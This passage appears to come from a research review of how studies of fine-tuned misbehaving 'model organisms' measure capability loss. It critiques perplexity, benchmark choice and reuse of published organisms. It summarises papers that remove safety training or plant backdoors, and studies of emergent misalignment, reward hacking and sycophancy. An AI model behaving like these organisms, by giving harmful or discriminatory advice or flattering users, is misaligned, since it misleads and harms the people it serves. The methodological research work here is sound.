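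The test text must therefore exclude the fine-tuning examples and close copies of them. It should also exclude other text from the same source or on the same subject, for the same reason that coding tests are ruled out for insecure-code models. If the training taught a model to comply with harmful requests, the test text should exclude refusals too. The model will give refusals a lower probability, so its perplexity on a text full of them would rise because of the intended change in conduct, not a loss of ability.

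Perplexity can also lead to different conclusions on web text and chat text. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) used perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check whether training on reformatted multiple-choice questions had harmed a model's general language ability. This is a sensible check for broad damage, but chat models mostly answer requests inside a chat template. Fine-tuning on bad replies may change those answers while hardly affecting how the model continues an encyclopedia article.

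Perplexity on chat text is closer to the model's normal work but harder to interpret. A model that has learned to write short, confident replies will tend to have lower perplexity on test replies in that style and higher perplexity on careful ones. The starting model's own replies are a particularly poor choice of test text, because that model predicts its own wording well and almost any change in style will look like damage. Human-written replies to harmless requests would be a fairer test, and a control fine-tune would show how much of any rise in perplexity comes from the change in style.

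### How perplexity can stay flat while instruction-following fails

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, but whether a reply follows an instruction can depend on one or two tokens. Suppose a 200-token reply must open with a particular word, and fine-tuning lowers the model's probability for that word from 0.9 to 0.1. The model now breaks the instruction nine times out of ten. If the other 199 probabilities stay the same, the loss rises by ln(9)/200, or about 0.011, and perplexity rises by only 1.1%, for example from 7.39 to 7.47.

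A perplexity calculation has the model predict each token from the correct earlier text, even after it has predicted a word wrongly. A mistake on the opening word therefore doesn't carry forward as it would in use, where the model continues from its own output. Perplexity can miss repetition for the same reason, because a model can't enter a loop when the text is fixed. Wang and colleagues compared two model organisms that showed their planted behaviour equally often, about 71% of the time. On ordinary chat requests, one replied normally and the other got stuck repeating itself.

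Improvements can also cancel losses in perplexity. Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so higher probabilities for some tokens can offset lower ones for others. Adding random noise that is equally likely to raise or lower each log-probability leaves the expected loss unchanged, but they found that the generated text got worse as the noise increased. They recommend also reporting KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so opposite changes don't cancel. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the flip rate was 0.981. Both measure how much the models differ, so a large value doesn't by itself mean lost ability.

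Benchmark scores can also diverge. In the false-fact experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, MMLU scores held steady but IFEval scores fell. The control model, which learned the true fact, also lost some instruction-following ability, so the gap between the two models is smaller than the false-fact model's full loss from the starting model. Learning any set of documents seems to have weakened that ability somewhat, and learning false ones to have weakened it more.

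### Published perplexity results

Few studies of misbehaviour fine-tuning seem to report perplexity or loss on held-out general text. Four searches of arXiv, a preprint server, for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none, but the searches were not exhaustive, so such studies may well exist.

Training loss measures how well a model has learned the bad examples, not how well it predicts anything else, so it isn't a check for damage to general abilities. In their 2023 study of harmful fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues used perplexity to select answers on MMLU, so the result was an accuracy score, not a perplexity measurement.

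*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses likelihoods for another purpose. The researchers took pairs of fixed replies, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how fine-tuning changed the model's preference between them. Write M for the change in the log-likelihood of the misaligned reply and A for the change in that of the aligned one. The preference shift is

ΔS = M − A.

ΔS averaged between 0.41 and 0.47 for the three fine-tuned models on the 50 pairs used for exploration, and about 0.29 on ten further pairs. This is good evidence of a change in preference, but the subtraction cancels any decline in prediction that affects both replies equally. For example, ΔS is 0.4 if M is +0.4 and A is 0, which means the model predicts the misaligned reply better than before. It is also 0.4 if M is −0.1 and A is −0.5, which means the model predicts both replies worse than before.

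Researchers who already calculate such likelihoods could add a perplexity check with little extra work by running the starting model, the misbehaving model and the control on two more texts, such as recent encyclopedia articles and human-written answers to harmless questions. If perplexity rises on both texts in the misbehaving model but not in the control, that would suggest the bad examples caused broad damage. If it rises only on the answers, the cause could still be a change of style, and an instruction-following test such as IFEval would be the natural next step.

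## Which studies report capability tests, and which leave them out

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often model organism papers report capability tests. The nearest substitute is Gupta and colleagues' judgement that some studies of emergent misalignment include standard benchmarks and find little drop in scores after fine-tuning, but few test a broader range of abilities. They cite only one example, the study that first reported emergent misalignment.

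Researchers could properly count which model organism papers report capability tests with a codebook that records which abilities each paper tested, on how many questions and against which model. Gupta and colleagues mention a systematic review of language-model benchmarks that used a similar codebook. That codebook marks eight of nine safety benchmarks as lacking a human baseline.

### A small count

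The table below shows which of fourteen papers report capability tests. Each paper fine-tuned models to misbehave or to see whether they would. Twelve were discussed earlier, and two are new. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on advice that suits one setting, such as keeping research data. The models then gave similar advice where it does harm, such as keeping an app's user data without consent. This is a borderline case because the training answers were appropriate. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) built 108 model organisms with four kinds of fault and trained them further to give consistent answers. The extra training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), but it increased sycophancy.

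This is a convenience sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often papers in the whole field report ability tests. The papers come from searches for work on fine-tuning models to misbehave and its side effects, so those with ability scores were more likely to turn up. The sample leaves out blog posts and some well-known papers, including the first study of emergent misalignment and the 2025 study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues that supplied six of EMERGE's datasets. A paper counts as checking only coherence if neither its main text nor its appendices report an ability test.

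The first three rows list attack papers, which show how someone could remove a model's safety training or plant a backdoor. The other eleven papers study the misbehaviour itself.

| Paper | Ability tests (number of questions, where known) | Compared with | Error bars, significance tests or repeats | Result | Only coherence checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MMLU (1,710), MT-Bench (80) | Starting model | None | MMLU down 2 points, MT-Bench down about half a point | No |
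| Zhang, Li and colleagues | MMLU, GSM8K (probably 64), BoolQ, PIQA | Starting model | None known | From −6.2 to +1.0 points, depending on the method | No |
| Dai and colleagues | MMLU (about 14,000), WebShop (500 tasks) | Starting model | None known | MMLU within a point; one model lost 12.9 on WebShop | No |
| Domingues and colleagues | ARC-Challenge (500), GSM8K (200), IFEval (200) | Starting model and control | Intervals mentioned but not given | −1.4 points on average; two of eight models lost more than 5 | No |
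| Costa and Vicente | MMLU (228) | Starting model | Significance test | No detectable loss | No |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | MMLU, IFEval | Starting model and control | None known | Mostly preserved, with some losses | No |
| *SoK* | HumanEval (164) | Starting model and control | Five runs of the test | From −7.0 to +4.9 points for Llama | No |
| Africa and Mani | MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA | Not clear from the main text | – | No ability scores in the main text | No |
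| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Multiple-choice maths (30) | Same organism without an intervention | None | A difference of one question at most | No |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | TruthfulQA only | Control, and starting model for GPT-4o | Significance tests | GPT-4o 19.5 points below its control | No |
| *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* | None | – | – | – | Yes |
| *An Emergent Mirage* | None | – | – | – | Yes |
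| Gupta and colleagues (their own fine-tuning experiment) | None | – | – | – | Yes |
| Bakman and colleagues | None | – | – | – | Yes |

### Attack papers and the rest

All three attack papers report general ability scores from before and after fine-tuning. Only four of the other eleven papers do: Domingues et al., Costa et al., Villegas-Suarez et al., and *SoK*. Another four report only coherence checks, and the remaining three report more than that but not general ability scores from both before and after.

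We would expect this pattern, because an attack paper has to show that the altered model is still useful, while a study of emergent misalignment can make its main point by showing that the model misbehaves.

The evidence is thin, however. Seven of the fourteen papers report before-and-after scores. If being an attack paper made no difference, the chance that all three attack papers would be among those seven is

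C(7, 3)/C(14, 3) = 35/364,

or about 10%. One more attack paper without ability tests would weaken the pattern further, and the way the sample was assembled may have distorted it in either direction.

A paper's main claim may be a better predictor of whether it reports capability tests than whether it describes an attack. Domingues and colleagues rank models by susceptibility, so they had to ask whether the most susceptible ones were merely damaged. Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning harms a model's ability to keep characters apart, which would mean little if it had harmed the model's other abilities equally. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ask whether a model that gives wrong answers still recognises right ones. Like an attacker's claim, all three claims depend on what the model can still do after fine-tuning.

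Attack papers don't necessarily test ability better. None of the three is known to give error bars for its scores, and Zhang, Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had no significant impact even though one of their six methods lowered scores by more than six points. A researcher who wants to show that an attack preserves ability has little incentive to look hard for a loss. EMERGE, which isn't an attack paper, compared its models with both the starting model and a control.

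### Cost

Researchers rarely explain why they left out an ability test, so readers have to infer the reasons. One likely reason is limited resources. Zhang and colleagues give this reason in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* for using judge models selectively, though they don't mention ability tests.

Their largest set of misconduct questions has 1,414 questions, and they sampled at least 50 answers to each, so each model gave at least 70,700 answers before any judging. Running all of MMLU, scored by option likelihood, would have added relatively little computation.

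*An Emergent Mirage* also leaves out ability tests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the opposite order. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o mini rate them for alignment and coherence. At about 700 steps per phase, a three-phase run involves roughly 84 rounds of testing and 33,600 answers. Testing ability at the start and after each phase would have added only four rounds.

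The amount of computation is a better reason to leave out agent tasks, since WebShop could require up to 50,000 replies from each model. It is also a good reason to use fewer questions when there are many models. EMERGE's 900 questions already require 93,600 answers or likelihood calculations across its 104 fine-tuned models, and testing every model on all of MMLU would add nearly 1.5 million more.

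Africa and Mani show that large-scale testing is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, had access to a national supercomputer and analysed 602 training runs. They report running MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, for every experimental condition. A small academic group may not be able to match that, but it can usually run one multiple-choice test on a handful of models.

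Habit probably matters as well. Bakman and colleagues took their judge prompt and score thresholds from earlier work, and *An Emergent Mirage* used the same coherence rule as the papers it checked. Researchers who reuse earlier scoring in this way get a coherence check without planning one, but they have to decide to add an ability test.

### Claims that don't depend on intact ability

Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about behaviour, functional impact and causal mechanisms, and argue that each needs its own kind of evidence. By their reasoning, a paper that claims only that a model misbehaves can reasonably omit an ability test.

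Bakman and colleagues make a claim of this kind. They trained models on 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. A developer who plans to train a model on such data needs to know this whatever the cause, because discriminatory hiring advice harms applicants even if the model gives it because it has become less able.

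The researchers also propose a mechanism for the result, context confusion, in which a model carries a learned behaviour into a similar-looking situation where it doesn't belong. They have indirect evidence against a rival explanation, general damage, because the harm was mostly narrow. After fine-tuning on the animal-breeding data, Qwen3-4B's misalignment rate rose from 0.6% to 34.4% on gender equality and went from 6.9% to 6.3% on physical safety, whereas a badly damaged model should have got worse at both.

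This argument is less convincing for the smallest Llama model. Training it on data about keeping and sharing information raised its misalignment rate on privacy questions from 2.4% to 31.2%. But training it on descriptions of risky physical acts also raised that rate, to 13.0%, so more than a third of the increase appeared even when the training data was unrelated to privacy. The risky examples may have made the model generally careless, or any training on short answers may have made it leave out the warnings the judge checked for. In the paper's example, a Llama model's numbered list of reasons to ask for consent shrank to a few sentences about preserving recordings. An instruction-following test before and after training would help show whether some of the change came from a loss of ability.

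*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* needs a capability test more, because it raises forgetting as a possible explanation. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite a model's safety training and return it to behavior learned in pretraining. To check this, they compared each misaligned model's harmlessness scores with those of the raw pretrained model, question by question. The average correlation was about 0.3, a modest resemblance. This comparison doesn't measure whether the models also lost other abilities. The correlations are valid without a capability test, but the researchers would need one to claim that only the safety training was lost.

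### Tests of an intervention

Some papers test general abilities for a different reason. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for the attention heads responsible for emergent misalignment. Attention heads are the components that carry information between words. In each of three models fine-tuned to misbehave, the researchers replaced the output of five heads with what those heads would have produced in the model before fine-tuning. In the model trained on bad financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. When the researchers instead replaced randomly chosen heads in the same layers, an average of 55.3% of answers were misaligned.

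An intervention like this could reduce misconduct by breaking the model, so the researchers gave each organism 30 elementary maths questions with and without the intervention. The scores changed by one question at most, and coherence didn't fall. This is reasonable evidence against severe damage, but a test of 30 questions could easily miss a moderate loss. The answer key weakens the test further, because the correct answer is C for 20 questions and B for the other ten. A model that always chose C would score 20, which is what the financial organism scored before the intervention. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that the check doesn't measure broad capability.

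The study didn't report a score for the starting model, so the test can't show what the original fine-tuning did to the model's general abilities. This matters because replacing a head's output moves the organism part of the way back to its starting model, which would undo damage as well as misconduct. Coherent answers from the financial organism rose from 118 to 132 out of 144 after the intervention, so something besides its alignment may have recovered. The comparison with random heads shows that these particular heads matter, but not that they affect only misconduct. Testing the starting model would have taken 30 more answers, though a useful comparison would need a much larger test.

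The same issue arises when researchers train an organism further. Africa and Mani measured sycophancy by giving models a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), and asking whether it was right. A model might agree in order to please the user, or because it can't do the calculation. One of their consistency methods increased measured sycophancy by 18.8 points, and damage to arithmetic could cause such a rise.

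They have evidence against this explanation. Training the organisms on their own unselected answers changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, so further training alone didn't cause the increase. But that control doesn't rule out damage specific to a particular consistency method. Asking for the greatest common divisor without suggesting an answer would check this more directly than MMLU, since it tests the one skill a model needs to spot the user's mistake.

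The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that a defence leaves ability unchanged, a researcher should compare the organism's scores before and after the defence. Showing that the organism itself is a competent model with a planted fault requires comparing it with the starting model. A paper that makes both claims needs scores for the starting model, the organism, and the organism after the defence.

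### Reusing published organisms

Researchers can save time by reusing a model organism that someone else has trained. If its makers tested its general abilities, a later study may not need to repeat those tests, but this depends on what the later study reuses.

Ability test results from one study can be applied most safely to another when both use the same weights, unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) analysed three published models, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Nadaf found that the three kinds of advice had shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. An ability test of those three models would apply directly to this part of Nadaf's work, provided that it covered the relevant abilities.

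It would not apply to the models that Nadaf trained or edited himself. In one experiment, he removed a small set of directions, which he associates with a reckless persona, from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. In another, he edited a finished model's weights to remove the same directions. He reports a perplexity of 17.3 for the edited model but gives no matched baseline, and rightly says that this can rule out only severe damage. The edit did almost no harm to the model's predictions if the unedited model scored 17.0 on the same text, but considerable harm if it scored 12.

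Nadaf also reports "capability costs", which a reader could mistake for losses of general ability. The model trained without the persona directions no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its adherence to that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another intervention made a model much less likely to write convincingly as a bad adviser on request. Both results matter to anyone who wants a model that can write villains, but neither measures general abilities such as arithmetic.

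Many studies reuse only the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* trained new 3-billion-parameter model organisms on published examples of bad advice. An ability score from a 14-billion-parameter organism trained on the same examples doesn't measure their abilities. In EMERGE, the same datasets damaged some models and not others, so each newly trained organism needs its own test.

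Extending a reused training recipe creates a similar gap. *An Emergent Mirage* trained its models in three phases, while the published model organism they were based on went through one. The paper cites earlier findings that networks can gradually lose their capacity to learn under continued training, and Zhang, Li and colleagues saw ability decline over repeated rounds. A capability score for the original organism would therefore not describe a model after its third phase.

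The original test may also be too narrow for the new purpose. Dai and colleagues' Llama model did nearly as well as before on MMLU but much worse on WebShop, so it would be a reasonable choice for a study of factual recall but a poor one for a study of agents. Researchers who reuse a model organism need to check which abilities the original researchers tested, as well as whether the scores held up.

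If no one has run a suitable capability test on an organism, the first researcher to reuse it can do so. Wang, Bau and Wallace did something close to this when they re-examined 19 published organisms and compared their MMLU scores. Testing the three organisms that Nadaf used would take four runs, one on each organism and one on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If the result for each question were published with the weights, every later study of the unmodified organisms could reuse those scores.
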